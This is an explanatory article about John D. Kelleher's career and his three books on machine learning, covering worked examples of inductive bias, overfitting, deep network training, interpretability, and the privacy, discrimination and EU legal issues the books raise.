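# John D. Kelleher: books on machine learning and public views on AI

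## Who is John Kelleher, and what are the three books?

John D. Kelleher (born 1974) is Professor of Computer Science at Trinity College Dublin and, since February 2024, director of ADAPT, a publicly funded Irish centre for AI research. He works on how computers process human language and on AI in medicine, especially stroke care. He has written or co-written three books for the MIT Press: a long university textbook on machine learning (2015, with a second edition in 2020) and two pocket-sized introductions for general readers, *Data Science* (2018) and *Deep Learning* (2019). All three came out before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so they describe the methods that led to today's chatbots but not the chatbots themselves.

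### Career

Kelleher earned a degree in computer applications from Dublin City University in 1997 and a doctorate in AI there in 2003. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Professor John Kelleher*, his doctorate dealt with language and vision in "situated dialogue", meaning conversation between a person and a robot or virtual world about the things around them. If someone tells a robot to fetch the ball near the box, the robot must work out which object the person means and how close counts as near. Kelleher worked on this problem for years afterwards, publishing papers on which objects in a scene stand out to a viewer and on what prepositions of place mean.

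After short research posts at Media Lab Europe and at DFKI, the German research centre for AI, Kelleher joined the Dublin Institute of Technology in 2005. The institute, which later became part of Technological University Dublin (TU Dublin), made him a professor in 2017. All three books date from this period. Irish Tech News described the textbook as the product of its authors' many years of teaching machine learning and working on data projects.

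Kelleher moved to the Hamilton Institute at Maynooth University in 2023 and to Trinity and ADAPT a year later. Science Foundation Ireland's *Professor John D. Kelleher Appointed Director of the ADAPT SFI Research Centre* (2024) describes his research by then, which included a tool to predict how patients will fare after an acute stroke and "digital twins", computer models of individual patients, for estimating stroke risk. His research also aimed to reduce the energy and data that language models and machine translation need.

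ADAPT's full name is the Research Ireland Centre for AI-Driven Digital Content Technology. Trinity coordinates it, Dublin City University co-hosts it, and ADAPT lists six other Irish universities as partners. The Irish government funds the centre through Research Ireland (formerly through Science Foundation Ireland), with additional money from industry and other outside sources. In 2021, Maynooth University put the total at €100 million over six years.

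ADAPT's successor, Rinn AI, opened on 1 July 2026. It is a national centre that builds on ADAPT and a sister centre called Insight, and Research Ireland has given it about €122 million for eight years. Engineers Ireland reported that its director is Noel O'Connor of Dublin City University. ADAPT is still open. It announced its annual staff awards on 4 December 2026, and the University of Galway's *Adapt project* gives its finishing date as the end of 2027. Both Trinity and ADAPT list Kelleher as ADAPT's director. Fondazione Menarini's speaker biography, *John D. Kelleher*, dates his directorship 2024–2026, so it may end this year.

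### Machine learning, with a loan as the example

Suppose a bank wants to know which applicants will pay back a loan. A programmer could ask an experienced lender for a rule and write it into a program. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies records of past loans, and an algorithm searches for a rule that fits them. The fitted rule is the model. It uses a new applicant's details to predict whether they will repay.

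In *Machine Learning for Predictive Data Analytics*, the lecture slides for the opening chapter of their textbook, Kelleher, Mac Namee and D'Arcy start with ten past loans. They list each borrower's occupation and age, the size of the loan as a multiple of salary, and the outcome. For example, a 34-year-old industrial worker who borrowed 2.96 times salary repaid, while a 41-year-old professional who borrowed 3.11 times salary defaulted. A single rule classifies all ten loans correctly by predicting default if the loan is more than three times salary and repayment otherwise.

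The slides then turn to a set of 25 loans, and the one-line model gets nine of them wrong. A longer model gets them all right. It predicts repayment when the loan is below 1.5 times salary and default when it is above 4 times. In between, it predicts default only for industrial workers under 40. Few people would find that pattern by looking at the table, and a real lender has far more rows and columns. Kelleher and his co-authors therefore see the real value of machine learning in cases like this. They also stress that a rule that fits old loans perfectly may not hold for new ones.

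A neural network is a different kind of model, made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A single unit can reproduce the one-line loan rule if it has a weight of 1 for the loan-to-salary ratio and 0 for age, subtracts 3 from the sum, and predicts default when the result is above zero. The borrower at 3.11 scores 0.11 and the borrower at 2.96 scores −0.04, so the unit sorts them correctly.

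In practice nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights, compares the network's predictions with what really happened to each loan, and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is the rate at which the error would grow if the weight increased slightly. This procedure, called gradient descent, requires units whose output changes smoothly, so designers replace the hard cut-off at zero with a curve.

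The 25-loan rule needs more than one unit. Some units can check separate conditions, such as whether the borrower is under 40, and units in a later layer can combine the results. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many such layers. Layers make training harder because the early units don't produce the final prediction and so have no error of their own to correct. Backpropagation solves this in two passes. The network first computes its prediction from front to back, and the algorithm then works from back to front to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Nobody decides in advance what the middle units should detect, and after training they often respond to patterns a loan officer wouldn't recognise. This makes it hard for people to understand why a model gave a particular output, which is known as the problem of interpretability.

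A large language model (LLM) is a very large deep network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage of text. After "the borrower stopped paying, so the loan is now in", a good model gives a high probability to "default". Because the correct next word is already in the text, developers can train on enormous quantities of it without anyone labelling it. To produce a reply, the program picks a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers make a chatbot such as ChatGPT by training the model further to follow instructions.

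### The textbook

Kelleher, Mac Namee and D'Arcy's *Fundamentals of Machine Learning for Predictive Data Analytics* (2015) is the most technical of the three books and by far the longest. "Predictive data analytics" means using predictive models to make business decisions, such as setting prices or detecting fraud. The book is for undergraduates in computing, engineering, mathematics or statistics, graduate students in fields that use prediction, and professionals who want a reference. Brian Mac Namee teaches computer science at University College Dublin. Aoife D'Arcy headed The Analytics Store, a data consultancy and training company, when the book came out. The company ran a machine learning course in 2016 and promoted it under the book's initials.

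The first edition, which one bookseller lists at 624 pages, has eleven chapters. Three introductory ones cover what machine learning is, how to turn a business problem into a prediction problem, and how to explore data before modelling. Four central chapters follow, each on one family of methods, and the loan example shows how the families differ:

- Information-based learning looks for the question that best separates good loans from bad, then the next best, and so builds a tree of questions.
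- Similarity-based learning finds the past borrowers most like the new applicant and predicts the same outcome.
- Probability-based learning calculates how likely default is, given what the bank knows about the applicant.
- Error-based learning starts with a weighted formula and adjusts the weights until the errors on past loans are small.

The next chapter covers evaluation. Two case studies follow, one on customers about to leave a company and one on classifying galaxies, and the last chapter discusses machine learning as an art. Each case study takes a project from the statement of the business problem to a system in use. Both use CRISP-DM, a standard six-phase plan for data projects in which building the model is the fourth phase, after understanding the business, understanding the data and preparing the data.

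The second edition of *Fundamentals of Machine Learning for Predictive Data Analytics* (Kelleher, Mac Namee and D'Arcy, 2020) keeps this order and adds three chapters. The one on deep learning sits between error-based learning and evaluation. The other two, on unsupervised and reinforcement learning, go beyond prediction from labelled examples. Unsupervised learning finds structure in data that has no outcome column, as when a bank sorts its customers into groups without knowing who defaulted. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. With four mathematical appendices, the book runs to 798 pages plus front matter. Kelleher and colleagues explain each approach in plain words before the mathematics.

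### The two short books

*Data Science* and *Deep Learning* both belong to the MIT Press Essential Knowledge series, which offers short expert introductions to topics of current interest. *Data Science* (Kelleher and Tierney, 2018) covers a field broader than machine learning in 264 small pages. Kelleher and Tierney define data science as the whole process of getting useful and non-obvious patterns out of large data sets, including collecting and cleaning the data and dealing with the legal and ethical questions that come with it. They trace its roots to the invention of writing for record keeping around 3200 BC.

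The order of the seven chapters follows that definition. Kelleher and Tierney first explain what data science is, what data are, and the technology for storing and processing them. The fourth chapter, "Machine Learning 101", is the longest at 54 pages. The fifth covers standard tasks, such as grouping customers into types. The sixth, on privacy and ethics, fills 38 pages, about a sixth of the main text, which is a generous share for an introduction of this size. The last chapter covers future trends and what makes projects succeed.

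Kelleher wrote the 296-page *Deep Learning* (2019) alone. The publisher presents the book as an accessible introduction to the technology behind speech recognition, machine translation and driverless cars. It opens with an overview of AI and machine learning and explains why learning from data is hard. Kelleher then explains how an artificial neuron works, tells the history of the field, and describes convolutional networks, used mostly for images, and recurrent networks, which handle sequences such as sentences. Next, he explains gradient descent and backpropagation in detail. He ends by looking ahead to new kinds of model and the challenge of interpretability.

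Kelleher is the sole author of *Deep Learning*, so it is the only one of the three books that can be taken as his view alone. The textbook and *Data Science* have co-authors, and neither table of contents credits chapters to individuals, so a claim in either book should be attributed to all of its authors.

### Reception

T.D. Wilson (2018), reviewing *Data Science* for the journal *Information Research*, called it an "excellent introductory text" and thought it would serve both as the basis of a first course and as an introduction for lay readers. The review is short and mostly descriptive. Science Foundation Ireland described the books as a group as "widely praised for their intellectual rigour and accessibility", but it is a funder and was announcing an appointment, so it is not a neutral source.

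Opinion on *Deep Learning* was divided. Brian Clegg gave it two stars in a review for the website Popular Science Books. He found that the book starts gently but becomes a "full-blown simplified textbook" by about halfway, with far more technical detail than a general reader wants. He thought it might work well as an introduction for computer science students, though the back cover did not present it that way.

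Bob Morris's *Deep Learning: A Book Review* is very different in tone. Morris called the book a "brilliant analysis", ranked it among the most valuable in the series and recommended it to all senior executives. But the review is largely a list of his favourite topics and a long quotation from Kelleher's conclusion, and Morris doesn't consider whether an executive without mathematics could follow the later chapters. His list places gradient descent on pages 187 to 198 and the start of the backpropagation account on page 210, so the hardest material does fall in the second half. Clegg therefore seems to be more accurate about the level at which the book is pitched.

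Clegg also objected that he found almost nothing on what goes wrong when people use deep learning in the real world: models that pick up correlations with no cause behind them, rare cases missing from the training data, and adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an input fool the system. The one exception he noted was a passing reference to how hard it is to explain a system's decisions, and how this conflicts with European data protection law. Morris's list shows four pages on interpretability. *Data Science*, published a year earlier, has more on the social side, but Clegg was right to judge a book sold on its own by its own contents. Kelleher researched adversarial attacks soon afterwards. The publication list at Trinity College Dublin includes two papers from 2021, written with Peru Bhardwaj and others, on how an attacker can corrupt models that learn from networks of linked facts.

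## What do the books say machine learning cannot do?

The textbook mainly warns that data alone can't determine which model is right. A learning method also needs assumptions, and wrong assumptions lead to wrong predictions. This is a matter of logic, so it applies to the AI of 2026 as much as to the methods of 2015. *Deep Learning* adds practical difficulties: networks with many layers were very hard to train for decades, labelled data are expensive, and people can't easily tell why a network gave a particular answer. Researchers have largely solved the training problem and can now avoid much of the labelling, but explaining a network's answers is still hard.

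### Why data alone are not enough

Kelleher and colleagues make the argument in their slides with a retail example. A shop wants to predict from a customer's basket whether the customer is single, in a couple or in a family. It records whether each basket contains baby food, whether it contains alcohol and whether it contains organic produce. These three yes/no answers give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of basket. A model assigns one of the three customer groups to each kind of basket, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible models.

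The shop then obtains records of five customers whose groups it knows, each with a different kind of basket. A model that fits all five must match the known group for each of those kinds, but it can assign any group to each of the other three. That leaves 3³ = 27 models that fit the data perfectly. The slides print six of the 6,561 models in full, and three of those, M2, M4 and M5, are among the 27.

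| Baby food | Alcohol | Organic | Known group | M2 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | couple | couple | couple | couple |
| no | no | yes | couple | couple | couple | couple |
| no | yes | yes | single | single | single | single |
| yes | no | yes | family | family | family | family |
| yes | yes | no | family | family | family | family |
| no | yes | no | unknown | family | single | single |
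| yes | no | no | unknown | couple | family | family |
| yes | yes | yes | unknown | single | family | couple |

For a customer who buys all three products, the three models make three different predictions, and nothing in the records supports one over the others. Kelleher and his co-authors call machine learning an "ill-posed problem" because the data don't determine a single solution.

Collecting more data helps less than one might expect. The slides use only three features. If the shop recorded ten yes/no facts about each basket, there would be 1,024 kinds of basket. A thousand records, all different, would leave 24 kinds unseen, and 3²⁴ models (about 282 billion) would fit those records perfectly. The shop could in principle wait until it had seen every kind, but then it would have a lookup table and nothing to predict. Real records also contain errors, and a model that fits every record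 fits the errors too.

To predict anything about a new basket, the method has to favour some models over others based on assumptions that don't come from the data. These assumptions are its inductive bias. Kelleher and colleagues distinguish two types. A restriction bias rules some models out, as when a method considers only straight lines. A preference bias ranks the models that are left, for example by putting shorter rules first. No method can learn beyond its examples without an inductive bias, so "bias" here doesn't mean a fault.

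The slides don't specify which of the surviving models to choose, but a preference for short rules would favor M4. It predicts a family if the shopper buys baby food, a single person if they buy alcohol but no baby food, and a couple otherwise. M5 needs the same rule plus an exception for people who buy everything. Most shopkeepers would also pick M4, but based on what they know about babies rather than on the five records.

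The idea is much older than the textbook. *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* (2020) credits the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in a 1980 report that such biases are at the heart of generalisation, and links the problem to David Hume's question of why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning doesn't let scientists draw conclusions from data without any theory, because every method of induction needs some conceptual starting point. In Andrews's view, the belief that machine learning needs none has damaged the science that relies on it. The same applies to chatbots, whose developers choose the design of the network, the text it trains on and the quantity it optimises. All of these choices affect how the model responds to a question that wasn't in its training text.

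### Underfitting and overfitting

No inductive bias suits every problem. Under the heading "No free lunch!", Kelleher and colleagues show what can go wrong, using the incomes of five people of different ages: 24,000 at age 21, 48,000 at 32, 83,000 at 62, 61,000 at 72 and 52,000 at 84.

The slides plot the possible fits without giving formulas, but the data are enough to work out two extreme cases. The best straight line keeps rising with age. It predicts about 57,500 for the 62-year-old, who earned 83,000, and about 68,400 for the 84-year-old, who earned 52,000. The line underfits because it is too simple to follow the pattern. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five points, but at age 95 it predicts an income of about 118,000, more than double that of the 84-year-old. The polynomial overfits, which cannot be seen from its perfect score on the five known people. A gentle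 curve that rises and then falls would be a better guess than either. Kelleher and his co-authors call balancing underfitting and overfitting the hardest part of machine learning.

Since training data can't reveal overfitting, practitioners hold some records back, fit the model to the rest and then test it on the held-back records. But the test is reliable only if the original sample is representative. If the shop gathered all its baskets at a branch among office blocks, the held-back baskets would come from there too, and a model could pass the test and still fail in the suburbs. *Μηχανική Μάθηση για Προγνωστική Αναλυτική Δεδομένων*, a set of Greek lecture slides by Athanasios Sakkas that draws on the textbook, has a section contrasting this problem, sample bias, with inductive bias. A better algorithm doesn't fix sample bias, so someone has to notice which customers are missing from the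 data.

Before any algorithm runs, people also decide what to predict, which records to use and which features to calculate. The one-line loan rule works only because someone thought of dividing the loan by the salary. *Personal Solutions to Chapter 1 of Fundamentals of Machine Learning* (2015) gives a reader's answer to an exercise in which students have to explain the common rule of thumb that 80% of the work on machine learning projects comes before the modelling.

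### Do very large networks break the rule?

Deep networks seem at first to contradict the lesson about overfitting. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the conventional view, in which a model's error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve. As the model gains adjustable numbers, the error falls while the model picks up real patterns, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. But if designers keep enlarging the model after it fits the training data perfectly, the error can fall a second time. Researchers call this double descent, and modern deep learning relies on models of that size.

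In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks could fit pictures with random labels, which is possible only by memorising them. The same kind of network still did well on new pictures when trained on the correct labels, so a model that can overfit severely does not always do so.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that neither result requires a new theory. The explanation is what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. The designer rules nothing out, but the method favours simple solutions among those that fit. Wilson demonstrates it with an ordinary polynomial, in which *w*ⱼ is the number that multiplies *x*ʲ. Training minimises

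misfit to the data + Σ γʲ*w*ⱼ², with γ greater than 1

Because γʲ grows with *j*, the penalty is larger for high powers of *x* than for low ones, and the polynomial bends only as much as it needs to fit the data. Wilson compared a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty to a 15th-degree and a 2nd-degree polynomial without it, on three problems and with varying amounts of data. The penalized polynomial did as well as or better than the others in every case. A 150th-degree version could fit pure noise, as Zhang's networks did, and still gave sensible curves for data with a real pattern.

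There is also a guarantee behind this, from a family of results that goes back decades. Suppose every possible model gets a weight *P* before anyone looks at the data, with the weights adding up to 1. Then, except with probability δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of independent examples. The formula depends on how strongly the method favoured the chosen model in advance, and the number of adjustable parts in the model doesn't appear in it.

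Wilson doesn't apply the formula to the shop, but it fits the retail example well. Suppose the five customers are a random sample and all 6,561 models start with equal weight. With δ at 5%, the formula limits the error rate of a model that fits all five records to 109%, which guarantees nothing. If the shop had given that model half of the total weight beforehand, the limit would be 61%, which is still poor but informative. With equal weights and a thousand customers, it would be under 8%. So a well-chosen bias can partly substitute for data, as the textbook's argument implies.

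For neural networks, the weight can depend on the size of the trained model's compressed file. Wilson reports that this method gave an upper limit of 16.6%, with 95% confidence, on the error of one image classifier with millions of parameters. Larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones, which helps explain why extra size can reduce overfitting.

Researchers disagree about where the preference for simplicity comes from. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* attributes double descent to the training algorithm, which is believed to favour some solutions without being explicitly programmed to. Wilson thinks the algorithm matters less, because simple solutions account for most of the weight settings that fit the data in a large network. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who picked weights at random until they found a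 set that fitted the data. The resulting networks did about as well on new cases as networks trained in the normal way. Wilson accepts, however, that it is still unclear why larger models favour simplicity more.

The textbook's account needs only a modest correction. A reader who took "complexity" to mean the number of parameters would now be badly misled. But the 2015 terms already cover Wilson's soft bias, which Kelleher and his co-authors call preference bias. The guarantee does not address sample bias, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples.

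*Deep Learning* covers this subject in less depth. Its first chapter introduces inductive bias and overfitting, but a Goodreads reader in 2024 was surprised by how little the book said about them afterward, and noted the absence of standard precautions such as cross-validation, which repeats the test with a different part of the data held back each time.

### Why deep networks were hard to train

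Kelleher's book on deep learning gives more space to a problem in training. Backpropagation sends error signals backward through the network. At each unit, it multiplies each signal from the next layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of the unit's output curve. If the slopes are small, the signal shrinks at every step.

Networks in the 1980s and 1990s often used the sigmoid curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number *z* into an output between 0 and 1. If the output is *s*, the slope is *s*(1 − *s*). The slope is largest, at 0.25, when the output is 0.5, and falls to about 0.01 when the output is 0.99. *Training Neural Networks*, lecture slides from University College Cork, gives these small slopes as the reason designers now rarely use sigmoids in the inner layers of deep networks.

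In a chain of ten such units with every weight equal to 1, the signal that reaches the start is at most 0.25¹⁰ of its original size, or about one millionth. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to this signal, so the early layers learn almost nothing while the last ones learn normally. Larger weights can compensate, but they can also make the signal grow out of control.

Poupart (2023) lists four common remedies in a lecture at the University of Waterloo:

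- Rectified linear units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope is then 1 or 0, and a signal that passes through ten active units keeps its full size.
- Skip connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, which gives the error signal a route back that avoids the shrinking.
- Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network during training, so that they stay in a useful range.
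- Pre-training prepares the layers before the main training begins, so that the weights don't start from random values.

A leading image-recognition network had eight layers in 2012, and one with skip connections had 152 in 2015. In *The problems with depth*, Bursuc describes the old difficulties as "fixed/softened" within a decade.

Kelleher's book already covered most of this in 2019. According to *charting Concept and Computation* (2024), a reader's chapter-by-chapter summary, vanishing gradients appear in the history chapter and again in the account of recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, so a 50-word sentence creates a chain of 50 steps. Kelleher explains a partial solution, the long short-term memory network, which has adjustable gates that control what it keeps and forgets. This limit has eased more than any other in the books. Today's language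 models mostly use a different design, the transformer, which connects distant words directly and so avoids the long chain.

### Data, hardware and explanations

Kelleher ends *Deep Learning* by urging readers to understand what the technology "is capable of, and its current limitations", in a passage Morris quotes. The last chapter covers three of those limitations.

One limit is the cost of data, since larger data sets need more people to label them. *Charting Concept and Computation* lists the ways around this that Kelleher discusses, including learning from unlabelled data and transfer learning, in which a model trained for one task becomes the starting point for another. The chapter also covers transformers and BERT, a language model from Google that developers could adapt to new tasks in this way. These were good developments to single out, because chatbots combine the same techniques.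 One Goodreads reviewer wrote in 2025 that developments the book singled out had gone on to change the world. Developers still need people's judgements for some of the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and expert labels are still expensive in fields such as medicine.

The chapter's record on hardware is more mixed. Kelleher writes that graphics processors made deep learning practical, that manufacturers were designing specialised chips, and that energy demand was becoming a concern. These trends have continued. He also considers quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, which imitate biological neurons more closely, but neither has replaced graphics processors and similar chips for training large models.

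Interpretability has been the hardest of the three to achieve. A bank employee could read the 25-loan rule aloud to a rejected applicant. A neural network trained on the same loans might predict equally well, but its decisions would depend on thousands of weights, none of which means anything alone. Kelleher says interpretability matters most when a decision affects an individual, which makes it a legal question as well as a technical one.

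The book describes two kinds of tool that help an engineer see what a network has learned. Feature visualisation searches for the inputs that make a given part of the network respond most strongly. Methods such as t-SNE turn the network's long lists of internal numbers into a flat map on which similar cases lie close together. Neither would show why the bank rejected the applicant. Researchers have since learned to identify some of the concepts that parts of a language model respond to, but they still can't routinely and fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer.

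Chatbots can be asked to explain their answers, but they generate the explanation in the same way as any other text. It can be clear and convincing without describing the calculation that led to the answer.

### What came after the books

The books treat a model as a tool for one job, such as sorting loans or translating sentences. *Fundamentals of Machine Learning for Machine Translation* (Kelleher, 2016), presented in Brussels that October, described language models as the part of a translation system that produces the output. Six years later a language model was the whole product, and people used it for thousands of tasks nobody had specified in advance. If a user puts a few examples in a question, the model will often follow the pattern without any change to its weights. Wilson, who finds little else about deep learning mysterious, counts the breadth of this ability among the things that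 set it apart.

This makes some of the textbook's advice harder to follow. A bank that predicts defaults can eventually check its predictions against who defaulted. A chatbot is first trained to predict the next word, and a likely next word may belong to a false statement, so a model can score well on its training task and still invent a source or a date. Testing is also harder, because a developer who trains on much of the public internet may not know whether the test questions, or close copies of them, were already in the training text, whereas a bank knows which loans it held back for testing.

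## What do the books say about privacy, discrimination and the law?

Of the three books, only *Data Science* treats these subjects at length. Its chapter "Privacy and Ethics" covers what organisations gain from personal data, then the harms, and then the technical and legal protections. Most of its account has held up, but the law has changed a good deal since 2018 and the chapter was written too early to cover chatbots. The textbook has no chapter on ethics, but a short passage warns that anti-discrimination and data protection law may stop an analyst from using a feature that predicts well. *Deep Learning* barely touches on these subjects outside its pages on interpretability.

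### What personal data are worth

Much of the commercial value of personal data comes from behavioural targeting. Kelleher and Tierney explain that advertisers collect records of the sites people visit, what they click on and how long they stay, and use those records in a predictive model to choose which ads each person sees.

Kelleher and Tierney cite two studies of how much targeted advertising is worth. In *The Value of Behavioral Targeting* (2010), Howard Beales found that targeted ads sold for 2.68 times the price of untargeted ones. An advertising trade group with an interest in the result published that study. In *Online Advertising, Behavioral Targeting, and Privacy* (2011), Goldfarb and Tucker reported that banner ads in Europe became about 65% less effective after a 2002 EU directive restricted tracking. They measured effectiveness by how much an ad raised people's stated intention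 to buy, not by sales. Still, both studies suggest that privacy rules cost advertisers money.

### Profiling

The chapter's best-known case is about pregnant shoppers. Charles Duhigg reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that the American retailer Target had found about 25 products that, when bought together, suggested a customer was pregnant. Kelleher and Tierney mention in an endnote that some women tell shops they are pregnant by signing up for new-mother programmes. A retailer can train a model on those women's purchases and then apply it to customers who haven't said whether they are pregnant.

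Duhigg also told the story of a father who learned that his teenage daughter was pregnant because Target had sent her coupons for baby items. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thinks this may never have happened, and that if it did, coincidence is a more likely explanation than prediction. But it considers the privacy risk real, because a marketing department that predicts pregnancy learns medical information about its customers.

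Asking each customer for consent doesn't solve this problem. If other women disclose their pregnancies, a model can use their data to identify a woman who keeps hers to herself. The book also cites *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), in which Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel made similar inferences from the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time.

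Kelleher and Tierney distinguish a person's digital footprint, which is the data that person leaves behind, from their digital shadow, which is the data others record about them. They compare a society that collects such data to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for prisons and hospitals. Staff could watch the inmates unseen, so the inmates had to behave as though someone was always watching.

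Profiling can also shut people out of opportunities. Kelleher and Tierney cite *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), in which Datta, Tschantz and Datta created simulated web users who differed only in the gender given in their Google ad settings, and sent them to job sites. Google then showed ads for a service that coached people for jobs paying over $200,000 to the "male" users 1,852 times and to the "female" users 318 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google, the advertiser or the bidding between advertisers caused the gap. A real woman would have had no way to notice it, because she wouldn't have seen the ads shown to other users.

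### How models repeat discrimination

A model can learn to discriminate without anyone intending it. Suppose a bank trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions, and the officers used to turn down women who would have repaid. The model learns to turn down similar women. Deleting the gender column may not help, because occupation and spending habits can reveal much of the same information. The usual tests wouldn't expose the problem, because the model correctly predicts what the officers would have decided.

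Predictive policing adds a feedback loop to sample bias, because the model's predictions affect the crime records it learns from. PredPol, a commercial system that the chapter discusses, used records of past crimes to predict where future crimes would happen and guide police patrols. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police patrol the north three times as heavily and so record 60 crimes there and 20 in the south. A model trained on these records will predict that three quarters of all crime will happen in the north. If police follow it, they will again patrol the north three times as heavily, and next year's records will seem to confirm the prediction.

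The book's references also cover Chicago's "heat list", which named people the police considered likely to be involved in a shooting. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put into Practice*, found that people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims than similar people who weren't on it, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Officers may have used the list as a list of suspects.

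Many police forces have since lost their enthusiasm for predictive policing. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in spring 2020 after a decade of use, following local resistance and national criticism over racial bias and civil liberties. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year. Oakland banned it in 2021, six years after campaigners there wrote an open letter against PredPol.

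### Differential privacy

One technical protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. It works by adding randomness, and a simple example is a survey that uses coin flips. For a full treatment, Kelleher and Tierney recommend *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they have ever used illegal drugs. Each person flips a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is. On average, half of the people tell the truth and another quarter say yes because of the second coin. If *p* is the true share of drug users, then

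share who say yes = *p*/2 + 1/4

If 350 people say yes, the estimate for *p* is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 20%.

No single answer proves that a person is a user. With 200 users in the group, about 150 of the yes answers come from users and 200 from non-users, so a person who said yes is still more likely to be a non-user. But a yes raises the chance that the person is a user from 20% to 43%.

Formally, a method is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data can never multiply the probability of any result by more than *e*^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. In the survey, a user says yes with probability 3/4 and a non-user with probability 1/4, so the factor is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

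The privacy makes the estimate less accurate. The standard error of the 20% estimate is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had told the truth. Researchers would need almost six times as many people to match that accuracy. The protection also weakens when the question is repeated. If the researchers asked the same person ten times, with new coin flips each time, ten yes answers would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely from a user as from a non-user. Organisations that use differential privacy therefore have to keep track of how much they have already revealed.

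Differential privacy protects the people whose data is used in a study or to train a model, but it isn't meant to prevent harm when a company applies the results to someone. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then charge a smoker more, even if that smoker never took part. Similarly, Target could train its pregnancy model with differential privacy and still identify pregnant customers.

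The book's references also cover federated learning, which McMahan and Ramage of Google described in 2017. Each phone trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, so the data stay on the phone. The changes can still reveal some information, so developers may add differential privacy. Both methods have become more widely used since the book was published. The US Census Bureau, for example, used differential privacy to protect the published results of the 2020 census.

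### The law in 2018

The chapter covers two kinds of law. Anti-discrimination law limits the grounds on which an organisation may treat people differently. Kelleher and Tierney cite the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Data protection law limits what organisations may do with personal data. Its principles go back to guidelines that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued in 1980. Under these principles, an organisation should collect only the data it needs, say what the data are for, and not use them for anything else without consent or legal authority.

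The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the protections there are narrower. For example, the chapter cites a 2013 California law that lets minors remove what they have posted online. The law helps with a teenager's digital footprint but does little about their digital shadow.

The European Union went much further with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced a directive from 1995. Kelleher and Tierney's book came out on 13 April 2018, six weeks before the GDPR began to apply. The regulation lets people see, correct and in some cases erase the data an organisation holds about them. The most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

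Article 22 is the most important provision for machine learning. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions apply for contracts, explicit consent and cases where a law allows it. Even then, the person usually has a right to human review and to contest the decision.

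It was unclear whether people also had a right to an explanation. The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but only its non-binding preamble mentions explaining a particular decision. Some scholars thought a general description of the system would be enough. Kelleher and Tierney point readers to Andrew Burt's introduction to this debate, which was sensible because no court had settled the question.

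The GDPR also had a limited effect on predictive policing, because police work falls mostly under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Lynskey (2019), in *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law*, examined both laws and called the protection they offer "precarious". One difficulty is that a map of likely burglaries doesn't name anyone, so it may not count as personal data.

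### How the law has changed

The EU Court of Justice has since answered much of the question about explanations. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A credit-scoring company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because the lender makes the final choice.

The ruling on explanations followed on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to know which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how, in a form that an ordinary person could understand. Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different data. If a company claims its method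 is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

A bank using the 25-loan rule in the textbook's slides could easily comply with the ruling. It could tell a 38-year-old industrial worker who asked for twice their salary that an applicant of 40 would have got the loan. A bank with a neural network could find a similar statement by changing the inputs and running the network again. This statement would explain how to get a different answer but not how the network works, so the ruling is less demanding than full interpretability.

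The EU has also passed the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses of AI, including predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. This ban covers predictions about people, so it would not stop a system like PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen. Rules for developers of general-purpose models, including LLMs, have applied since August 2025.

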